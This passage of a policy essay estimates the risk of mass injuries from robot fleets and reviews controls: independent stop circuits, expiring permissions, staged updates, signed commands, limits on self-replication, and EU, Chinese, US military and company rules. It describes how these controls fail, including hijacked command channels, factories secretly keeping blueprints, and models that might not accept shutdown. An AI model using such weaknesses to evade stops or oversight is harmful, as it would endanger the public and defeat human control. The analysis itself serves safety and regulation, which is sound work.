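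average injuries a year = events per year × share of robots affected × number of robots × injuries per affected robot

Suppose a bad update goes out once in 100 years, affects 10% of ten million robots, and seriously injures one person per 1,000 affected robots. The average is 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10 serious injuries a year, but most years would have none, and a bad update would cause 1,000 at once.

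Bad updates look like a minor problem on average, because they would add only ten injuries a year to the 100 to 1,000 from independent sensor failures. That corresponds to a β of between 1% and 9%, which is within the range that IEC 61508 gives for field equipment. The danger would also be hard to see in the injury record. There is about a 90% chance that no bad update occurs in the first ten years, so a regulator could monitor the fleet for all that time and see only injuries from independent failures.

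If a company updates its robots every week, one bad update in 100 years is one in 5,200 updates. The assumption that only 10% of the robots are affected may also be too optimistic, since 85% of the drones fell at one light show. If 85% of the robots were affected, there would be 8,500 injuries.

The harm from 1,000 simultaneous injuries depends on where they happen. If the bad update reached all 10,000 robots of one fleet in the invented city, it would seriously injure ten people, and the city's hospitals could treat them. The harm would be much worse if all 1,000 injuries happened in one place, or if the same update also stopped the ambulances.

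### A limit for accidents with many deaths

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has published limits for both individual and collective risk. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets the individual limit for a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year from an activity. A chance of one in a million per year counts as very low.

Limits on individual risk cannot protect against a global catastrophe. If robots killed 5 million people once every 1,000 years, at random among the world's 8 billion, each person's risk of being killed would be about 1 in 1.6 million a year, below the level that HSE regards as very low.

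HSE therefore has a separate criterion for societal risk, the risk of many deaths in one event. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure goes back to a group of industrial plants on Canvey Island in the Thames. Government ministers judged the risk from these plants barely tolerable after improvements.

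If one in 20 of the people seriously injured by the bad update died, it would kill 50 people once in 100 years, which is 50 times as often as the limit allows. To comply, the company would have to make such an update 50 times rarer or reduce the number of deaths it could cause.

For larger accidents, analysts plot the frequency F of events with at least N deaths against N, on scales where each step is a factor of ten. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, withdrawn guidance for inspectors of chemical sites, assumes that the limit follows a line with a slope of −1. An accident with ten times as many deaths then has to be ten times as rare:

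F = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N per year

| Deaths in one event | Highest tolerable frequency per year |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 5 million | 1 in 500 million |

### Objections to extending the line

HSE's criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and HSE warns that it may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Extending it from 50 deaths to 5 million applies a judgement about a few chemical plants to a death toll 100,000 times larger.

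The slope is also a choice. At −1, the product of deaths and frequency stays the same, so one event with 5 million deaths counts the same as 100,000 accidents with 50 deaths each. Someone who thinks the single event is worse, because it could destroy the institutions a society needs to recover, would choose a steeper slope. A slope of −2 gives a limit of 1 in 50 trillion. The withdrawn guidance, however, reports that research had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight, and it favors the expected number of deaths as a measure.

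What should count as one activity is also debatable. HSE's limit is for a single industrial activity, so a country with 500 sites exactly at the limit would have an accident with 50 or more deaths about once a decade. Similarly, if each fleet counted as one activity and 20 companies each had a fleet at the extended limit, the combined chance of 5 million deaths would be 1 in 25 million per year. HSE counts a whole pipeline or railway line as one activity, and robots that take orders from one command channel resemble a railway more than thousands of separate factories. Robot companies could still argue that ten million machines do the work of thousands of sites and deserve a larger allowance.

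The objection that would change the limit most is that it ignores benefits. HSE calls a risk "tolerable" when society is willing to live with it in return for some benefit. If a fleet prevented 1,000 deaths a year on the roads and in hospitals, it would break even in expected deaths with a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of killing 5 million people. That chance is 100,000 times the extended limit. Few governments would accept this trade if they understood it, partly because many of the dead might never have benefited from the robots. Still, a limit that ignores benefits could keep out machines that save lives.

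Given these objections, the figure of 1 in 500 million is the result of applying a chemical-plant rule consistently, not an established standard. A regulator who wants a looser target should be able to say which step of the calculation to change.

### Whether tests could show such a figure

If a test produces no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about three divided by the number of hours tested. Showing that a protective stop meets the stricter end of level d therefore takes 30 million robot-hours without a dangerous failure. The 20,000 robots in the invented city would accumulate those hours in nine weeks, and ten million robots would do so in three hours.

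Running more robots does not provide more evidence about the faults they share. Ten million robots that run the same software for a year provide one year of evidence about how often a bad update reaches them all. To show that an accident with 50 deaths happens less than once in 5,000 years, the company would need 15,000 years of operation without one. To show that it meets the extended limit for an accident with 5 million deaths, the company would need 1.5 billion years.

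Testing updates in simulation is faster than waiting, but not fast enough. With weekly updates, a rate of one bad update in 5,000 years is one in 260,000 updates, and showing this would take 780,000 trial updates without a dangerous result.

Another approach is to multiply the failure probabilities of several safeguards. If a review misses 1 in 1,000 bad updates and an independent monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those, only one in a million gets through. But if the two share 10% of their failures (a β of 10%), because the same engineers wrote both or the same AI model runs both, about one in 10,000 gets through. That is 100 times the calculated rate, and testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the error. A claimed probability of 1 in 500 million depends almost entirely on assumptions about independence that nobody can test to that level.

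A rate of hijacking or deliberate misuse derived from past years may no longer apply, even if it rests on plenty of data, because an intruder who finds a weakness can use it the same day.

For hazards like these, whose likelihood is very uncertain, HSE assumes the event will happen and considers only the consequences, much as American analysts do for chemical and nuclear sites. For a robot fleet, the regulator would ask how many machines one fault or command can reach and how much harm they can do before they stop. If no update could reach more than 10,000 robots before someone checked the results, the bad update in the example would injure ten people instead of 1,000. Inspectors could test this cap in an afternoon by trying to exceed it.

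## Stopping fleets and limiting replication: design rules and law

Capping how many robots one update can reach lowers the share of machines that go wrong together, which is one factor in the harm relation. Other measures lower the number of machines, the harm each does per hour, or the time until they stop.

| Measure | Factor it lowers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop circuit separate from the AI model and the network | Hours until stopped | The robot falls or blocks a road |
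| Permission to operate that expires | Hours until stopped | A network outage stops every robot |
| Staged updates | Share going wrong together | The fault appears only after the last stage |
| Signed commands | Share going wrong together | The company signs a bad command |
| Separate keys and software for parts of a fleet | Share going wrong together | One server holds all the keys |
| Limits on area | Harm per machine | The robot misjudges its position |
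| People who can intervene | Hours until stopped | Too many machines for too few people |
| Control of parts, energy or instructions | Number of machines | Stockpiles and substitutes |

### Stopping one robot

A stop command that passes through a robot's AI model depends on the component that may be at fault. A safer design adds a separate, much simpler circuit that can cut power to the motors whatever the model does. A button on the robot or a short-range radio signal could trigger it without the internet or the company's servers.

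The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires parts of such a design. Stop controls must take priority over start controls, and releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine. An autonomous mobile machine must perform its safety functions itself, even while a remote supervisor is giving it orders. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the limits of those functions in ways that could create danger, including while the machine is learning.

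Cutting the power can also do harm, because a drone in flight will fall and a humanoid may drop the patient it is carrying. Under the regulation, an emergency stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements first. A humanoid could have five seconds to put down its load and sit, and then the circuit would cut the power whether or not it had finished. In the invented city, the 10,000 robots with the faulty update together injured 20 people an hour, so a five-second delay would add about 0.03 injuries.

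A robotaxi that stops in a middle lane may be more dangerous than one that pulls over first. Firefighters also need a way to move a robotaxi after it stops.

### Permission that runs out

An intruder may be able to block a stop command. The EU regulation requires remote-controlled machines to stop if no validation signal arrives within a set time. A company could apply the same principle to an autonomous fleet by giving each robot a permission to operate that expires unless a server renews it. Blocking the server's signal would then stop the robot. This fails if the intruder controls the server and keeps renewing the permissions.

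Suppose the company in the invented city notices the fault at once and stops renewing the robots' permissions to operate. If permissions last an hour and expire at staggered times, the robots run for another half hour on average and cause ten serious injuries. With five-minute permissions, they cause fewer than one. But a five-minute network failure would then stop all 10,000 robots wherever they were. As a compromise, each robot could slow down after five minutes without a signal and park within the hour.

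Chargers can provide a second time limit that doesn't depend on the robot's own software. If they supply power only to robots with a valid permission, a robot without one can run for at most one battery charge, which is ten hours in the example.

### Updates in stages

With staged updates, a company sends new software to a small group of robots and moves on to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. If the first group has 100 robots and each stage is ten times larger, the sixth stage reaches ten million. With a day between stages, this takes five days, so a company that updates weekly would spend most of each week rolling out the update.

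The first group has to be large enough to reveal the fault. At one serious injury per 500 robot-hours, 100 robots running for a day would injure about five people, so the company would almost certainly notice. But the bad update in the reliability calculation injured only one person per 1,000 robots. A group of 100 would have a 90% chance of injuring nobody, in which case the update would pass. So the company also has to count near misses. If there were 100 near misses for every injury, the same group would have about ten near misses.

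Staging does not catch a fault that needs a rare trigger, such as the floods that trapped Waymo's cars. An intruder could also hide a change in an update and activate it only after every robot had installed it. Staging also delays repairs, and a company that has just discovered a security hole will want to fix every robot at once, even though its engineers have had little time to test the fix. It would be safer to stage the fix and park the robots that don't have it yet, although customers would lose their service.

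### Signatures and separate keys

A digital signature lets a robot check that a command came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has altered it. Each command also needs a date or serial number, or an intruder could record a valid command and send it again. If DJI's vacuums had obeyed only commands signed by their owners, Azdoufal probably could not have steered the other 7,000, although their camera images might still have leaked. Signatures don't protect against a company's own mistakes, because a faulty update from the company also carries a valid signature.

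Giving each part of a fleet its own key limits how many robots one theft can expose. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each year of stealing any given key. If one key controls 10,000 robots, thieves take over 100 robots a year on average. With ten keys for 1,000 robots each, the average is still 100, because a theft is about ten times as likely. But the most robots a single theft can expose falls from 10,000 to 1,000. It rises back to 10,000 if the company keeps all ten keys on one server.

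Separate software would protect against more kinds of failure, but it costs more and each version gets less testing. Separate keys do not protect against errors from a shared AI model, such as those Claude Fable 5.1 repeated throughout the RoboHarm tests.

### Limits on area

Robots do less harm if they stay away from people. Under the EU regulation, a self-learning machine's control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space. An autonomous mobile machine must work in a protected enclosure or be able to detect people and obstacles, and some machines must do both.

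Software boundaries fail if the operator puts them in the wrong place, as at the Orlando drone show, or if the robot miscalculates its position, as some drones did in Sydney. A locked door or a kerb too high for the wheels stops the robot even when its map is wrong.

### The danger of a central stop

Police could not quickly stop a large fleet by disabling robots one at a time. At the typical American ratio of officers to residents, the hypothetical city has 4,600 officers, about 1,100 of them on duty at any time. If each officer on duty disabled one robot every ten minutes and did nothing else, stopping 10,000 robots would take an hour and a half, and the robots would seriously injure about 15 people in that time.

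A central channel could stop robot fleets within seconds, but an intruder who took it over could halt every delivery robot and robotaxi in a country during an earthquake. The channel is less dangerous if it can only carry a stop signal, because an intruder then can't use it to steer robots. Someone local should have to check each group of machines before it restarts.

The company must also choose how many channels have to agree before the robots stop. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of failing when the company needs it, and an intruder has a 1% chance each year of taking it over.

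| Robots stop on a signal from | Chance that a necessary stop fails | Yearly chance that an intruder can stop the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two channels | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two channels | 2% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three channels | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two out of three looks best if the channels fail independently, as these figures assume. If a tenth of the failures affect all three channels at once, both chances rise to about 0.12%. The channels would therefore need different radio links, software and staff. Delivery robots do little harm standing still, so letting either of two channels stop them may be the better choice.

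None of these arrangements protects against an owner who holds all the keys and wants the robots to do harm. A court or regulator could hold an independent stop key, but then the government could stop every private fleet, while nobody outside the government could stop its robots. The main limit on the harm the government's robots could do may then be how many it has.

### Human supervisors

The EU regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have, "where relevant", a remote supervisory function that lets a person stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate while this function is inactive.

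This works well for a few machines but poorly for a fleet. The supervisor may act only when they can see the machine's surroundings, directly or by camera. If checking each robot's surroundings takes 30 seconds, one person needs more than eight hours to stop 1,000 robots. Read literally, the rule also allows a remote stop only while the machine's protective devices are working, although a supervisor most needs to stop a machine when those devices are not working. The regulation sets no maximum number of machines per supervisor, even though a shortage of remote staff stalled the robotaxis in San Francisco.

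### The Foresight Guidelines

The best-known rules for self-replicating machines began at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Drexler and Merkle were among the participants. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) presents the sixth draft. The rules are voluntary, and developers score their own compliance from 0 to 5.

In the version Freitas and Merkle reproduce, the first development principle is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The safeguards in the design rules include broadcast control, vitamin parts, encrypted instructions, expiry dates and audit trails. The drafters had molecular machines in mind, and not every safeguard works equally well for a robot factory.

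Under broadcast control, one central computer keeps the plans and sends instructions to many simple constructors, which carry them out as they arrive. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell, where the nucleus keeps the DNA and sends instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes. Switching off the computer stops growth at once, however many constructors there are.

In another of their examples, tiny robotic arms build more arms, doubling in number from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 and so on. The arms need an outside supply of ready-made parts, power and control signals, so cutting off any one of these stops the doubling. Freitas and Merkle therefore call the system very "inherently safe".

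A robot factory could also receive the program for each job from outside and delete it afterwards, but this would be hard to enforce. The description of NASA's lunar seed would fit on a memory card, so a factory could secretly save its instructions and would then no longer need to receive them. An AI system that could design the parts itself might not need saved instructions.

### Encryption, expiry dates and audit trails

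The Guidelines recommend encrypting a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error turns the whole blueprint into nonsense. A machine with a damaged blueprint then cannot reproduce, so small errors cannot build up over generations into a new kind of machine. Robot factories can easily get the same protection by running only files whose signatures match. Neither method stops someone with the key from changing the design on purpose. Dyson found encryption the most interesting of the proposals because it also protects against hijacking, and he wondered whether living cells had evolved something similar against viruses.

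Limiting each machine's lifespan may do little to slow replication. Suppose each machine makes a copy every 30 days and expires after 90 days, when it has finished its third. The population still multiplies by about 1.84 every 30 days, compared with 2 if the machines never expired. To stop growth this way, each machine would have to expire before finishing its second copy. A fixed calendar expiry date that all copies inherit works better, provided the machines cannot change their clocks.

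Inspectors can use audit trails to detect growth, but the trails do not prevent it. If every robot has a registered serial number and every factory records what it makes, inspectors can look for robots or parts that do not match the records. The EU regulation already requires manufacturers to keep logs of safety-software versions for five years, though for checking compliance rather than counting machines. A dishonest owner could falsify the records, so inspectors would also need figures from suppliers.

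### Control points for robot factories

The Guidelines propose vitamins that do not exist in nature. In their criteria for a benign design, Freitas and Merkle explain that their own molecular assembler would get its carbon from simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene or butane, so that it would not compete with living things for food. A robot factory does not need an artificial vitamin, because it already depends on products that few suppliers can make.

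Advanced chips are the hardest of these to replace, because making them takes an industry of its own. But they are easy to hoard. If each robot needed half a kilogram of electronics, one 20-tonne load would supply 40,000 robots. Many of the same chips go into phones and cars, so a supplier might not know that a buyer was building robots.

Precision gears are heavier and have fewer uses, so large orders are easier to notice. But gear makers are expanding, and automated machine shops could eventually produce gears too. Gears are therefore a useful control point now, but will probably be a weaker one within a few years.

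Cutting off energy stops new production, and it also stops existing robots once their batteries run down. A factory is easy to disconnect from the grid, but robots scattered through a city are harder to cut off, since all 20,000 in the example would draw only about 6 megawatts, and cutting power to whole districts would also affect hospitals. Solar panels and generators would weaken this control further.

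*Approaches to limiting self-replication*, from the Dercuano collection of engineering notes, proposes that the smallest unit that can copy itself should be very large, perhaps more than a metre across. It estimates that this would lower the risk of exponential growth by a factor of about a quadrillion compared with a cell-sized replicator. That factor roughly matches the difference in volume, but it is a misleading measure of risk because a machine with a quadrillion times the volume starts about 50 doublings closer to any given total mass. Larger replicators are still much easier to find and contain, and they usually take longer to copy.

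### Whether a leaky ban would help

Freitas and Merkle want national and international law to prohibit replicators that are not inherently safe. Jacobstein doubts that a ban would be enough, since one that was 99.99% effective would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. For example, he says a party to the treaty against biological weapons was violating it on a massive scale almost from the start. Limits on nuclear weapons have worked better, partly because the raw materials are scarce, whereas nanomachines could use carbon, which is abundant.

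How much this objection matters depends on the doubling time. A group with one ten-thousandth of the world's productive capacity needs 13.3 doublings to match everyone else's starting capacity. At Freitas's 100 seconds per doubling, that takes 22 minutes. For a robot industry that doubles once a year, it takes more than 13 years, during which inspectors could look for the factories. A ban that a few people evade may therefore be nearly useless against microscopic replicators but still considerably slow a robot industry.

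Jacobstein also concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls. The Guidelines protect much better against accidents than against deliberate misuse. He suggests an "immune system" of machines that detect and disable hostile replicators, but acknowledges that an attacker might turn it against itself, as in an autoimmune disease.

### European and Chinese rules

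The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces its 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to a document published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. The regulation includes rules on stopping, and it requires machines to be protected against foreseeable malicious interference and to record changes to their software. It also requires that the failure of a wireless connection not create a dangerous situation.

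The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI systems, including human oversight. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, says manufacturers should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these are due to apply by 2 August 2028. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date for high-risk AI in other regulated products and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. AI-controlled machinery will spend about 18 months under the Machinery Regulation before the AI-specific rules have to apply.

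One EU rule comes close to covering a fleet. If machines are designed to work together, their stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment whose continued operation would be dangerous. The rule clearly applies to a production line, but it is much less clear that it applies to 10,000 delivery robots that share a dispatcher.

China's new national standards for humanoids cover individual robots rather than fleets. After the Wuhan outage, China suspended new licences for driverless cars across the industry, but this was a response to a failure and set no standing limit on how many cars could fail together.

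### Military policy and the United Nations

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended, or else stop the attack or request further input. The directive also requires clear procedures for operators to switch functions off.

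Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, three senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms requires new approval. Exemptions include certain supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming weapons. The directive doesn't cover unarmed robots, and it sets no limit on how many autonomous weapons the armed forces may have. When the Pentagon released it, the official in charge of the policy told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

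The policy may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text was apparently still the latest public version in early December. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Its planners received their first deadlines two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

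International rules are at an earlier stage. Governments meeting at the UN in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States proposed a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even a strong treaty on weapons might not cover civilian robots that someone hijacked or ordered to attack people.

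### Company codes

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. Under the draft, the models would have to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. If the training works, robots running these models will be easier to stop, but each robot still needs a separate stop circuit in case the training fails.

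Companies can also refuse certain uses of their models, but a government customer may object. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes how the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026. Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Such voluntary limits are weakest when the customer is a state, and states are also the most able to build very large armed fleets.

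### The missing rules and the case for waiting

None of these laws, policies and codes limits how many robots one update or command may reach, or requires a test that stops a whole fleet. Among them, only the Foresight Guidelines, which are voluntary, restrict machines that build copies of themselves.

There are reasons not to rush regulation. The Foresight Institute argued in 2000 that developers should adopt their own controls before governments imposed "reflexive, or poorly informed" ones. Jacobstein warns that overly strict rules could drive research underground, put law-abiding countries at a disadvantage and delay benefits such as clean water and better medicine. The law professor Glenn Reynolds argues in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology that requiring the best available technology holds back further development. For example, a law that required today's stop circuit could discourage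 developers from designing a better one.

Freitas and Merkle quote an account of a rule that delayed the use of microbes to clean up oil. After a scientist patented a genetically engineered oil-eating microbe in 1981, US authorities prohibited the use of engineered microbes outside sealed laboratories. The delay lasted a few years, until scientists improved the microbes by other means. The microbes then removed oil from soil and water at about a fifth of the usual cost.

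Voluntary rules have sometimes worked. Jacobstein points out that private laboratories submitted their genetic experiments for review under the US guidelines on recombinant DNA, though they were not required to. Regulators later relaxed those guidelines. Dyson found the Foresight Guidelines "a bit too cautious" and thought they could be relaxed too. Being able to relax rules later is also a reason to start with strict ones.

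Joy suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, which would give them a financial reason to be careful. This could work for accidents of ordinary size, but at an illustrative $1 million per death, 5 million deaths would cost $5 trillion, far more than any insurer could pay.

Regulators could wait to see which versions of staged updates and separate keys work best before requiring them, because companies can add both to robots already in use. The case for waiting is weaker for a separate stop circuit, because it is hardware, and fitting one to ten million robots after a disaster would be slow and expensive. Humanoids are still rare, so requiring the circuit now would cost little.

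A law against self-replicating machines would be harder to write. The Foresight Institute's example of two desktop factories shows that the more dangerous machine may be one that can't copy itself, and a humanoid robot factory that buys its parts would fall outside a strict definition of self-replication. Regulators could begin by requiring large robot makers to report their output, their main suppliers and how much of the work robots do. If robot production was becoming less dependent on people, those reports would show it while the supply of chips and gears could still limit growth.
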